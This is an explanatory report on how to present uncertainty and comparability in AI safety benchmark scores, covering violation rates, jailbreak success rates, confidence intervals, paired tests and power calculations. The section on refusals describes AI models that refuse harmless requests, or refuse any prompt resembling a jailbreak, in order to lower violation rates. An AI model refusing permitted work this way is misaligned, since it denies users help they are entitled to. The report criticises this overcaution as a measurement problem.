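# Showing uncertainty and comparability in published AI safety benchmark results

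## What a safety score measures and when two scores can be compared

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts used to measure how often an AI model produces harmful output. Testers send the model every prompt, label each answer as acceptable or unacceptable under a written standard, and publish the share of unacceptable answers. AI developers, governments and independent testing groups put these shares side by side in tables and charts. MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI tests, has a general safety benchmark called AILuminate. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of grades for nontechnical users who have to decide whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use.

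### From prompt to percentage

A more recent MLCommons test shows each step between a prompt and a published figure. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful requests to eight AI models, first plainly and then as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards.

The prompts came from AILuminate. MLCommons had hired three main suppliers to write 24,000 prompts, spread evenly over 12 categories of hazard such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Half went into a confidential official set and half into a practice set. Maple and colleagues took 264 prompts from the practice set, 24 for each of 11 hazards. To choose them, they ran the practice prompts on 12 models, kept only the prompts that at least two models had answered unsafely, and ranked these by how many models had answered safely. Two reviewers then chose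 short, clear prompts from the top 75 in each hazard.

Each of the eight models received each plain prompt as a single message with no conversation before it, which produced 2,112 answers. The *judge* is the person or, more often, the AI model that decides whether an answer counts as a violation. If a judge flags 40 answers in 1,000, the published score is 4%, whether or not the judge was right. Here the judge was a group of AI models that first checked whether an answer was a clear refusal. If it wasn't, they gave it one mark from 0 to 2 for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and another from 0 to 2 for how much practical help it gave. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale made the answer a violation.

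Human reviewers labelled 859 answers to check this judge. By their labels, the judge passed 16.4% of violating answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as violating. The second error rate cannot hold across the whole test, because wrongly flagging that many safe answers would have produced higher totals than Maple and colleagues report. Presumably the labelled answers were harder to judge than average. The final percentage is based on the judge's labels, so it measures harmful answers only indirectly.

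The last step is to divide the number of flagged answers by the number of prompts. The judge flagged 11.08% of the 2,112 answers to the plain prompts, which works out to 234. This is a *violation rate*, the share of test prompts on which a model gives a response that breaks the benchmark's safety standard. A model with 40 violations on 1,000 prompts has a rate of 4%, and lower is better. The figure for the jailbreak versions was 18.65%. This is an *attack success rate*, the share of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed, under a stated attack and a stated number of tries. If 30 of 200 jailbreak prompts work at the first try, the rate is 15%. The definition includes the number of tries because a tester who allows more of them will get a higher figure from the same model.

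*Test conditions* are everything besides the model that can change its score: the prompts, the judge, the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator gives the model), the settings, the safeguards and the number of attempts. One model might score 3% with a safety filter and 9% without one. Ghosh and colleagues warn that safeguards can affect a score without testers seeing them, because a model tested through its developer's online service may have safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

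A *percentage-point difference* subtracts one rate from another, and a *ratio* divides one by the other. In the jailbreak test, the rise from 11.08% to 18.65% is a difference of 7.57 points, or a ratio of about 1.7. The choice of measure can change which result looks worse. Under attack, the rate for non-violent crimes rose from 8.85% to 20.45%, and the rate for child sexual exploitation rose from 5.21% to 14.78%. Non-violent crimes had the larger rise in points (11.59 against 9.57), but child sexual exploitation had the larger ratio (2.8 against 2.3).

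Ratios are also unstable when the smaller number is very small. The rate for violent crimes rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, nearly elevenfold. But each hazard had only 192 plain-prompt answers, so 1.56% is just three answers. The ratio would have been 16 if the judge had flagged two answers and 8 if it had flagged four.

### Three questions a reader may bring to the table

A benchmark directly measures a model's *benchmark rate*, which is its rate on the exact prompts in the test. The measurement is still uncertain because the model can answer the same prompt differently on another run and the judge can make mistakes. Testers can reduce the first source of uncertainty by repeating the test.

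The *generalized rate* is the model's rate on the wider population of prompts that the test prompts stand for. A model that violates on 4% of the test prompts might violate on 5% of that population. Most readers probably want the generalized rate, not the rate on the 264 test prompts alone. Estimates of the generalized rate have wider uncertainty, because they have to allow for which prompts happened to be included in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws the equivalent distinction for accuracy, using 22 models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly on a benchmark's exact questions but not on the population behind them. The same reasoning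 applies to violation rates, because accuracy and violation rates are both shares of test items.

The answer to the second question depends on how the testers chose their prompts. The AI developer Anthropic's guide *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger, unseen set of possible questions, so a high score may be partly due to luck. This approach requires a roughly random sample, which the jailbreak test did not have. Its first filter removed prompts that almost every model handled safely, which raises the violation rate, and its ranking then favoured prompts that most models handled safely, which lowers it. Nobody can therefore tell from the 11.08% what the rate would have been on all 12,000 practice prompts, and Maple and colleagues caution that their prompts are not a random sample of each hazard.

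A violation rate does not measure how much harm a model causes in use. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, from risk, which combines how likely a harmful event is with how severe its consequences would be. They write that their list of hazards was "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". For example, under one of their rules, the judge checks only whether an answer to a medical, legal, financial or electoral question gives advice and whether it carries a disclaimer. Dangerous medical advice can therefore pass if it carries a disclaimer, while accurate advice without one is a violation.

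The percentage also doesn't measure how often real users ask for such things or what they do with the answers. AILuminate has 1,000 official prompts in each hazard category, but real requests are unlikely to be spread so evenly. So a model with half the violation rate of another won't necessarily cause half the harm. It may well cause less, other things being equal, but the test can't be used to work out how much less.

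Evidence on harm has to come from people using the systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the agency's ARIA programme adds field tests with human users in realistic settings to the usual testing and attacking of models. In August, NIST (2026) also announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world impact of AI systems.

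### Two conditions for a comparison

Two scores support a claim about two models only if they measure the same thing in the same way and the gap between them is larger than the noise.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) splits the first condition into two parts for attack success rates. First, the quantities behind the numbers must be comparable. Some published jailbreak studies have given one method far more tries than another, which is like ranking two medical treatments by comparing two-year survival on one with three-year survival on the other. Second, each number must be a valid measurement of its quantity, which requires prompts that are harmful and a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. If either part fails, collecting more data makes the results more precise but does not make the comparison valid.

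Version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark found that attacks raised the violation rate of text models by 19.8 points, and version 1.0 found an increase of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues rule out reading the difference of about 12 points as an improvement in AI models' resistance, because the two releases used different models, prompts, attacks and judges. A chart with both figures could lead readers to make that mistake.

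*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judges. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find the best that each can do, since a prompt that suits one model may badly understate another's ability. The guidance mostly concerns capability tests and excludes attacks on safeguards, so applying it here is an extension. The rule on judging applies equally well to safety tests. Varying the prompts needs more care, because a fixed list of attacks measures resistance to that list, while attacks tailored to each model measure resistance to a determined adversary. Both results are useful, but a table that mixes them in one column fails the first condition,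 that scores be measured in the same way.

The second condition concerns chance. Suppose one model violates on 4 of 100 prompts and another on 2 of 100. If the first had violated on one fewer prompt and the second on one more, they would have tied. With 40 and 20 violations on 1,000 prompts, the gap is still two percentage points, but chance is now a poor explanation for it. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. For 40 violations on 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.6 of a percentage point. A *95% confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range, using a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the same 4% score, the range is about 3% to 5%.

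Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in a safety score: the choice of prompts, mistakes by the judge, and variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a research review, adds differences in hardware and test environment. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for sampling variation but not for a judge's consistent mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues thought were the largest source of error in their own benchmark. These mistakes partly cancel when the same judge labels two models being compared, unless it mislabels one model's answers more often because of their style.

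### Refusals

Two scores can meet both conditions and still mislead a reader about which model is better. In the jailbreak test, a clear refusal always counts as non-violating, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have a violation rate of zero. Maple and colleagues note that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

They also describe a less extreme version, in which a developer trains a model to recognize common features of jailbreaks and refuse any prompt that has them, even when the underlying request is harmless. Three of the eight models in their test had lower violation rates under attack than on the plain prompts. The violation rates alone are not enough to tell whether this reflects refusals of that kind, real robustness, a failure to understand the disguised request, or a judge that could not decode the answer.

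Badly chosen prompts further distort safety scores. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another team's jailbreak study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The test scores a model as unsafe if it helps with this request and safe if it refuses, even though an ordinary user would complain about the refusal.

Reports can address this by publishing, next to the violation rate, the share of plainly harmless prompts that the model refuses. Suppose two models each violate on 2% of harmful prompts, but one refuses 3% of harmless requests and the other 30%. Most buyers would not consider them equal, yet a table with only violation rates would show them as tied. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, which would expose a model that does nothing. A refusal rate measures unnecessary refusals more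 directly, since a model can do well on capability tests and still turn away a nurse who asks about overdoses. The refusal rate needs its own prompts, judge and interval.

### Evidence on how to display the scores

Several kinds of evidence can inform how publishers present this information, but none covers the whole problem. Statistical theory gives the amount of noise to expect from a given number of prompts, under assumptions about how the testers chose them, but it doesn't show how readers will interpret an interval. Repeated measurement, in which testers run the same models again with another judge or more attempts, shows how much scores shift for reasons the theory leaves out, though only for the models and conditions tested. The published record of developers, security firms and governments shows which of these details publishers usually disclose, but a common format may still be a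 bad one.

Determining whether people understand a display requires experiments on readers. If an experiment used material other than AI results, applying its findings to a safety table is an inference, which is weaker the less that material resembled a list of models with hazard scores.

Cigarettes are a closer parallel. US law requires hazard figures for each brand of tobacco product, in a form that does not mislead a lay person, and researchers have studied what smokers conclude from such figures. A smoker comparing brands' toxin figures has to infer harm in use from a laboratory measurement, as does the reader of a violation rate, so these studies can show how people misread a table of hazards. They don't help with refusals, because a model can lower its violation rate by refusing useful work, and nothing comparable lowers a cigarette's toxin figure.

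## Confidence intervals for one model and for the gap between two

A violation rate is a proportion, so its standard error (SE) depends on only two numbers, the rate p and the number of prompts n:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose model A violates the safety standard on 8 of 400 prompts. Its violation rate is 2%, and its standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which for model A is 0.6% to 3.4%.

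The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Testers can use it because the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve, a result known as the central limit theorem. The approximation is very good with many prompts and a rate near 50%, but it breaks down close to zero, where safety scores often lie.

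### Why the usual formula fails near zero

If a model has no violations, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that a model with a clean score on ten prompts never fails. With one, two or three violations, the lower end of the interval falls below zero on any benchmark with more than a dozen or so prompts. In the jailbreak test, for example, 3 of the 192 plain-prompt answers about violent crime were violations, and the usual formula gives an interval of −0.2% to 3.3%.

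Readers can see that something is wrong when a violation rate is negative. A larger problem is that intervals that look sensible miss the true rate too often. If a model with a true rate of 2% is tested on 100 prompts, it has a 13% chance of producing no violations (0.98^100), in which case the formula gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate. Exact calculation shows that the formula's "95%" intervals contain the true rate only 87% of the time. With 400 prompts, the figure is still just under 90%. When a sample happens to include few violations, the formula underestimates both the rate and the standard error, so the interval can be too short to reach the true rate.

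The Wilson interval, which E. B. Wilson published in 1927, avoids this by working from the true rate to the score. To build one, take each possible true rate, calculate the standard error that this rate would produce, and keep the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For model A, a true rate of 3.9% has a standard error of 0.97 points, so a score of 2.0% is just close enough and 3.9% stays in. A true rate of 4.5% is too far away. With x violations on n prompts and z = 1.96, the algebra gives:

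(x + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

The first part is the centre of the interval, which is the rate the model would have if the tester added about two violations and two acceptable answers to the results. Because of this adjustment, the interval always has some width.

| Result | Rate | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
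| 3 of 192 | 1.6% | −0.2% to 3.3% | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| 8 of 400 | 2.0% | 0.6% to 3.4% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| 14 of 400 | 3.5% | 1.7% to 5.3% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45.1% to 54.9% | 45.1% to 54.9% |

At a score of 50%, the two methods give the same interval after rounding. At 2%, the Wilson interval is higher than the other method's and extends further above the score than below it, which is appropriate because the true rate can be further above 2% than below it. For the model with a true rate of 2%, Wilson intervals contain that rate 94.9% of the time with 100 prompts and 95.4% with 400.

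The main alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees coverage of at least 95%. This makes the interval wider, though the extra width hardly matters for model A (0.9% to 3.9%). Software for either interval is easy to find. For example, *evalci* (2026) describes a library for comparing language models that includes both.

### What a score of zero rules out

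A model with a true violation rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of producing no violations in 300 prompts. So a result of 0 in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, which is the upper bound at the 95% level. The "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n when there are no violations in n prompts.

The 1.0% bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. The Wilson interval in the table splits that allowance between two sides, so it reaches 1.3%. Either is defensible, but a table should use one convention throughout and name it, because a reader could mistake the gap between 1.0% and 1.3% for a difference between models.

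*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the exact version to public collections of harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. On 2,100 prompts, the largest collection in the paper's review, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. The paper also calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would still pass StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 prompts, without a violation 73% of the time.

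When a model has no observed failures, the lower end of the confidence interval for its failure rate cannot be above zero, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes for Clopper-Pearson intervals. A model that fails once in 500 prompts will score 0 of 300 more often than not, the same score as a model that never fails. It is therefore better to print "0 of 300 (below about 1%)" in a table than "0%". Even this bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, and only if the judge missed no failures.

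### How many violations the usual formula needs

Intervals of any kind are fairly new to AI testing. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Evan Miller (2024), of Anthropic, tried to change that with *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He made five recommendations:

- Calculate standard errors from the central limit theorem, and print each one in parentheses under its score, along with the number of questions.
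- Use a larger, "clustered" standard error where questions come in related groups.
- Ask the model each question several times to reduce noise.
- Compare two models question by question instead of comparing their totals.
- Before running a test, use power analysis to work out how small a gap it can detect.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected to the first of these in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They agreed that results need error bars but argued that those based on the central limit theorem are bad for small benchmarks, which are becoming more common as test questions get harder and more expensive to write.

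Their evidence comes from a simulation, so they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 rates at random from between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then built intervals by several methods and counted how often each contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. The bootstrap, a popular method that redraws the observed results thousands of times to see how much the average moves, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Like the usual interval, it shrinks to zero width when the observed rate is zero, because every redraw also has a rate of zero.

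Wilson intervals came close to the intended coverage at all four sizes, and so did a simple Bayesian method. A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, which describes how plausible each possible true rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues used a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After x violations on n prompts, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the interval is its middle 95%. For model A this gives 1.0% to 3.9%, the same as Wilson to one decimal place, so the choice between the two methods for a single score is mostly a matter of taste.

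The simulation's design favoured both methods in ways that matter for safety scores. It favoured the usual formula because the true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so very few were as low as 2%, where that formula does much worse than 92.5%. It also favoured the Bayesian method, whose prior assumed exactly the distribution the true rates came from. Bowyer and colleagues checked the effect of this by drawing the rates from other distributions, including one centred at about 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small sets, which is better for safety scores than being too narrow, and the excess shrank quickly with more data.

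Miller and his critics disagree less than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, though they don't name a size at which it becomes safe. When violation rates are low, the number of violations is a better guide to whether the formula is safe than the number of prompts. Model A's 400 prompts produced only eight violations, and a reader who sees Miller's format, "2.0% (0.7%)", will probably reconstruct the faulty interval of 0.6% to 3.4%. Arawjo prefers printed intervals to standard errors because standard errors assume a normal distribution and invite overconfidence. A Wilson interval takes no more effort than the usual interval and matches it where the usual one works, so there is little reason to print anything else beside a single violation rate.

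### Related prompts

Every interval so far assumes that each prompt adds fresh information. Safety benchmarks often break this assumption by including the same harmful request in several wordings or under several attacks. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so a tester learns much less from ten versions of one request than from ten different requests.

Miller's clustered standard error accounts for correlation between scores in the same group. For every pair of prompts in a group, the calculation multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average. These products are mostly positive when scores in a group rise and fall together. The calculation then sums the products across all groups, counting each pair twice, divides the sum by n², and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered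 standard error.

On real results from Anthropic's models, the size of the correction varied widely. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. MGSM has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. For RACE-H, another reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

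Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly, using maths problems made from templates with interchangeable names and numbers. One small language model answered all the problems, and Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 to see how much its score varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with 10.

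A standard formula from survey research predicts most of this loss. With m prompts per group and a correlation of ρ between prompts in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template the factor is about 2.8. By this formula, the 100 problems carried as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. In the 10-template case, redrawing whole templates, the bootstrap equivalent of Miller's correction, raised coverage to 85%, well short of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated groups of questions, where only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group reached the right coverage at every size. Qiu got better coverage, between 93% and 98%, by estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval by the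 factor above.

The maths results don't show how strongly safety prompts cluster. Software tasks from the same code repository, which Qiu also studied, had a correlation of only about 0.03. Rewordings of one harmful request are presumably closer to the maths templates than to the software tasks, but a publisher would have to measure this. For example, the 192 answers about violent crime, three of which were violations, came from putting 24 prompts to eight models. If a prompt that produces a violation in one model tends to do so in the others, the Wilson interval of 0.5% to 4.5% is too narrow.

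### Repeated answers, and which rate the interval describes

Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into one part from the choice of prompts and another from the model's varying answers to each:

Variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

If the tester runs each prompt K times and averages the scores, the second term shrinks by a factor of K and the first does not change. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Two answers per prompt then cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats can reduce it further, but never by more than two thirds in total.

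How much a safety test gains in precision from sampling several answers per prompt depends on how the model fails. Two models could both give violating answers 4% of the time on a test of 1,000 prompts. One always fails on the same 40 prompts, while the other has a 4% chance of failing on each prompt. Sampling ten answers per prompt instead of one would reduce the second model's standard error from 0.6 to 0.2 percentage points, but it wouldn't reduce the first model's, because every repeat gives the same result.

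A model can be inconsistent on single prompts while its total barely changes. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest in which Anthropic's Opus 5 had a count of 9 out of 18 on one set of items in the first run and 8 out of 18 in the second. Only 11 of the 18 items got the same verdict both times.

Testers who sample several answers per prompt can make two mistakes. One is to count ten answers to each of 400 prompts as 4,000 prompts, even though the answers to each prompt are a cluster like any other. The other is to lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to get a steadier score. Miller advises against this. In his example of a true-or-false test, removing the randomness makes the model always right or always wrong on questions where its answer was close to a coin toss,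 which triples the variance between questions. Lowering the temperature also means testing the model under settings that its users may not have.

An interval for the benchmark rate has to cover only the variation within prompts, while one for the generalized rate also has to cover the variation between prompts. The usual formula combines the two, which can't be separated when each prompt has only one answer. NIST therefore finds the resulting interval valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A publisher who wants the narrower interval has to run each prompt more than once and should state that the result applies only to the prompts tested.

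Keller and colleagues also recommend the *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression in which the odds of a correct answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. The regression is "mixed" because it treats question difficulties as random draws from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the results at once. In the data from 22 AI models, this method and simple averaging gave similar scores for generalized accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals and simple averaging the widest, with averaging over repeated answers in between.

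The method also provides information about the benchmark. The 22 models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one with questions about small tables of data and the other with logical arguments to check. The models were more consistent on any single table question than on any single argument, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. The same analysis of a safety benchmark could distinguish a model that always fails on the same 40 prompts from one that fails at random.

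The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, chiefly about how difficulty varies between questions, and the narrow intervals may be wrong if those assumptions are. NIST points out that the method offers some ways to check them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) has already applied the method to safety-related tests, fitting mixed models to results from SafetyBench and BBQ, which tests for social bias. But the 22-model study measured accuracy, and a model with eight violations in 400 prompts provides little information for fitting the regression. Arawjo reports that Keller and colleagues themselves see limits to any such method on very small benchmarks. For the headline figure in a safety table, a Wilson interval is easier to check and less prone to error.

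### The gap between model A and model B

Suppose model B answers the same 400 prompts as model A and commits 14 violations, a rate of 3.5%. Model A committed 8, so a headline with the phrase "75% more violations" for B would be accurate.

The Wilson intervals for A (1.0% to 3.9%) and B (2.1% to 5.8%) overlap, but Arawjo warns that comparing error bars by eye does not establish whether the models are tied. Each interval describes only one model, so it doesn't show whether the two models fail on the same prompts, which also affects the uncertainty of the gap.

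A *paired comparison* uses this information by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Suppose the full results are as follows:

| | B violates | B does not violate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violates | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A does not violate | 9 | 383 | 392 |
| Total | 14 | 386 | 400 |

On 388 prompts the models did equally well or equally badly. The whole gap comes from the other 12, of which B failed 9 and A failed 3. The difference is 6 prompts in 400, or 1.5 percentage points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error in terms of the two disagreement counts, b and c:

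SE of the gap = √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

The standard error of the gap is √(12 − 36/400) / 400, or 0.86 points. The 95% interval is 1.5 ± 1.7, or −0.2 to 3.2 points. It includes both 0 and 3, so these results are compatible with no difference between the models and also with B being worse by 3 points.

Without pairing, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.70² + 0.92²) = 1.16 points, and the interval would run from −0.8 to 3.8. Pairing makes the interval a quarter narrower without requiring more data, because the effect of prompts that are hard for both models cancels out. The *Disentangling* paper, which compared models before and after extra training, found that paired standard errors were 18% to 91% as large as unpaired ones.

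With so few disagreements, the bell-curve approximation behind this interval is again unreliable, so an exact test is a useful check. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, describes the exact McNemar test, which treats each prompt on which the models disagree as a coin toss. If A and B were equally safe, each of the 12 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3, in either direction, would be 598 in 4,096. The p-value is therefore 0.146, well above the conventional limit of 0.05. The *evalci* library switches to this exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

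There are better intervals than the simple one. *Calculation and rejection diverge* pairs the McNemar test with Robert Newcombe's interval for the gap, which combines the two Wilson intervals with the correlation between the models. For A and B, it runs from about −0.3 to 3.6 points, which is slightly wider than the simple interval but leads to the same conclusion. Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian paired method, which had the best coverage in their simulations of up to 100 questions. In Arawjo's simulations, its performance deteriorated beyond about 125 questions, so it would be a doubtful choice for these 400 prompts.

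The same two headline scores can support quite different conclusions, depending on how many failures the models share:

| Both violate | Only A | Only B | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | −0.2 to 3.2 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 8 | 14 | −0.8 to 3.8 | 0.29 |

In all three rows A scores 2.0% and B scores 3.5%, with the same overlapping Wilson intervals. The first row gives fair evidence that B is worse, because B failed on every prompt that A failed and on six more, but the last row gives hardly any. A reader who has only the two totals cannot tell these cases apart and must use the unpaired interval. Miller therefore asks publishers to print the gap, its standard error and the correlation between the two models' scores (0.46 in the example). The count of shared failures would serve the same purpose and is easier to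 understand.

He also gives a made-up example in which one model beats another on two benchmarks out of three, by larger margins than it loses the third, so it looks better from the scores alone. Paired intervals show that both wins could be noise and that the loss is real.

The interval for the gap between A and B still depends on the 400 prompts being unrelated. If they were 100 requests, each worded four ways, and the differences between the models had a correlation of 0.5 across wordings of the same request, the interval would widen to about −1.2 to 4.2 points.

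The headline "75% more violations" correctly describes the results on these prompts in this run, but as a claim about the models it needs an interval. The standard large-sample formula for a ratio of paired proportions gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.92 to 3.3, so B's true violation rate could be anywhere from 8% lower than A's to more than three times as high.

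## Noise thresholds, ranks and grades

Models A and B scored 2.0% and 3.5% on the same 400 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from −0.2 to 3.2 points. A publisher still has to decide whether to show them as different, as tied, or as first and second. A *noise threshold* is the smallest difference between models that the publisher will present as real. The publisher sets it before seeing the results, to avoid choosing one that a favoured model just clears.

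### The smallest detectable difference

The usual threshold is 1.96 standard errors of the gap. If two models have the same true rate, chance alone will produce a gap at least that large in 5% of tests. This limits false alarms but does little to prevent real differences from being missed. If the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap will fall short about half the time.

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a true gap of a given size, and the conventional target is 80%. To reach it, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

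smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of the gap

A tester can turn this around to find the number of prompts. For two models with rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of prompts, each model needs:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, calculated before rounding. For rates of 2.0% and 3.5%, the answer is about 1,860 prompts per model. If both models answer the same prompts, the calculation uses d, the share of prompts on which they disagree:

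n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Models A and B disagreed on 12 of 400 prompts, or 3%. At that rate, a paired test needs about 1,040 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.5 points. With 400 prompts the chance was about 41%, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

The paired formula depends on d, which is unknown before the test. The test needs 515 prompts if B fails wherever A fails, but about 1,910 if the models never fail on the same prompt. A tester can estimate d from a pilot or an earlier release, or use the unpaired figure to be cautious. Related prompts raise all these numbers. With four wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5 between them, a requirement of 1,040 prompts rises to 2,600.

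The table gives the smallest gap that an unpaired test can detect with 80% power when the safer model has a rate of 2%.

| Prompts per model | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|
| 400 | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points |
| 1,860 | 1.5 points |
| 12,000 | 0.5 points |

Published comparisons often involve smaller gaps than these. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's two best models 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, according to a tracker from the security firm Gray Swan. An unpaired test would need about 92,000 trials of each model to detect that difference reliably.

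### Differences large enough to matter

Given enough prompts, almost any two models will differ detectably. Statistics can't show whether the difference matters, because that depends on the hazard and the use. A half-point difference may be trivial for unlicensed financial advice but serious for help with making weapons.

A publisher can deal with this by also deciding in advance the smallest difference that would matter to a reader. Suppose it is one point. If the interval for the gap between two models is −0.3 to 0.4 points, it rules out any important difference, and the publisher can call the models equivalent. An interval of 0.2 to 0.6 shows a real difference that is too small to matter. The interval for A and B, −0.2 to 3.2, is too wide to show whether the difference matters. A table that only marks significant gaps would give neither A and B nor the equivalent pair an asterisk, so readers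 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The publisher also has to state whether this second number is a percentage-point difference or a ratio.

### Why overlapping intervals don't show a tie

Two models can differ significantly even when their individual intervals overlap, so the many readers who take overlap to mean no difference can miss real differences. Suppose one model violates on 40 of 2,000 prompts and another on 62 of a separate 2,000. Their Wilson intervals overlap, at 1.5% to 2.7% and 2.4% to 4.0%, but the interval for the difference between their rates runs from 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points, which excludes zero (p = 0.03).

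The overlap test adds the two margins of error, as if chance had pushed one score up and the other down by the full margin at once. This is unlikely, so the standard error of the gap is smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. If both models have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s, but a gap of 2.77s is already significant. Pairing increases this mismatch. In the earlier example, A and B shared eight failures, and the gap was significant even though their intervals overlapped.

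When two 95% intervals don't overlap, the gap between the scores passes the usual significance threshold. Harvey Goldstein and Michael Healy (1995) proposed drawing shorter bars, 1.39 standard errors on each side, so that two models' bars would overlap roughly when the difference between them isn't significant. But these are only about 83% intervals, so a reader who takes them for 95% intervals will think each score is more precise than it is.

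### Many models at once

A table of 15 models contains 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally safe, a 5% threshold would flag about five pairs as different on average, and the chance of at least one false finding would be about 82%.

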